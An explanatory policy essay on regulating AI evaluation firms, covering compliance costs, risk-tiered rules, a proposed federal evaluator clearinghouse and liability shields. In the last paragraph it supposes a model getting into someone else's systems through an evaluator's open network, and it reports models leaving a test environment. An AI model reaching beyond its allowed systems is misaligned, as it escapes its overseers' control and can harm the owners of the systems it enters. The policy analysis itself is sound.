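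A more serious objection is that new duties would take up evaluators' time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators sometimes get days instead of weeks before a release, and often share one connection with strict usage limits. The duties would also be hardest on small firms. For example, if compliance cost $500,000 a year, it would take 10% of revenue at a $5 million evaluator and 1% at a $50 million one.

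One answer is to make the rules stricter for more dangerous work. In Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points to biomedical research, where the protection a laboratory needs depends on the material it handles. For AI, the strictest rules could cover tests of hacking ability with the safeguards switched off, and a firm that asks a chatbot multiple-choice questions could be exempt. The Next Web argues for regulating evaluators' security, but the same rules should apply to AI labs, because OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test environment.

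The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, 2026) proposes a federal body to address the shortage of evaluators. The body would accredit auditors against minimum standards, help to finance them through an opt-in industry fee and assign them to audits. The main aim is independence, since labs currently choose their own testers. The body could also help with continuity, because it would know which other auditors were qualified and available when one failed. However, it would need protection from budget cuts and political pressure, because every lab would depend on it.

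Legislators also have to decide who pays when a test goes wrong. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the June draft included a liability shield for verification organisations. There's a decent argument for protecting evaluators whose honest opinions turn out to be wrong, since few firms would otherwise take the work. That argument doesn't apply to an evaluator that leaves a network open and lets a model into someone else's systems. The shield should exclude that kind of damage, and evaluators should have to insure against it.
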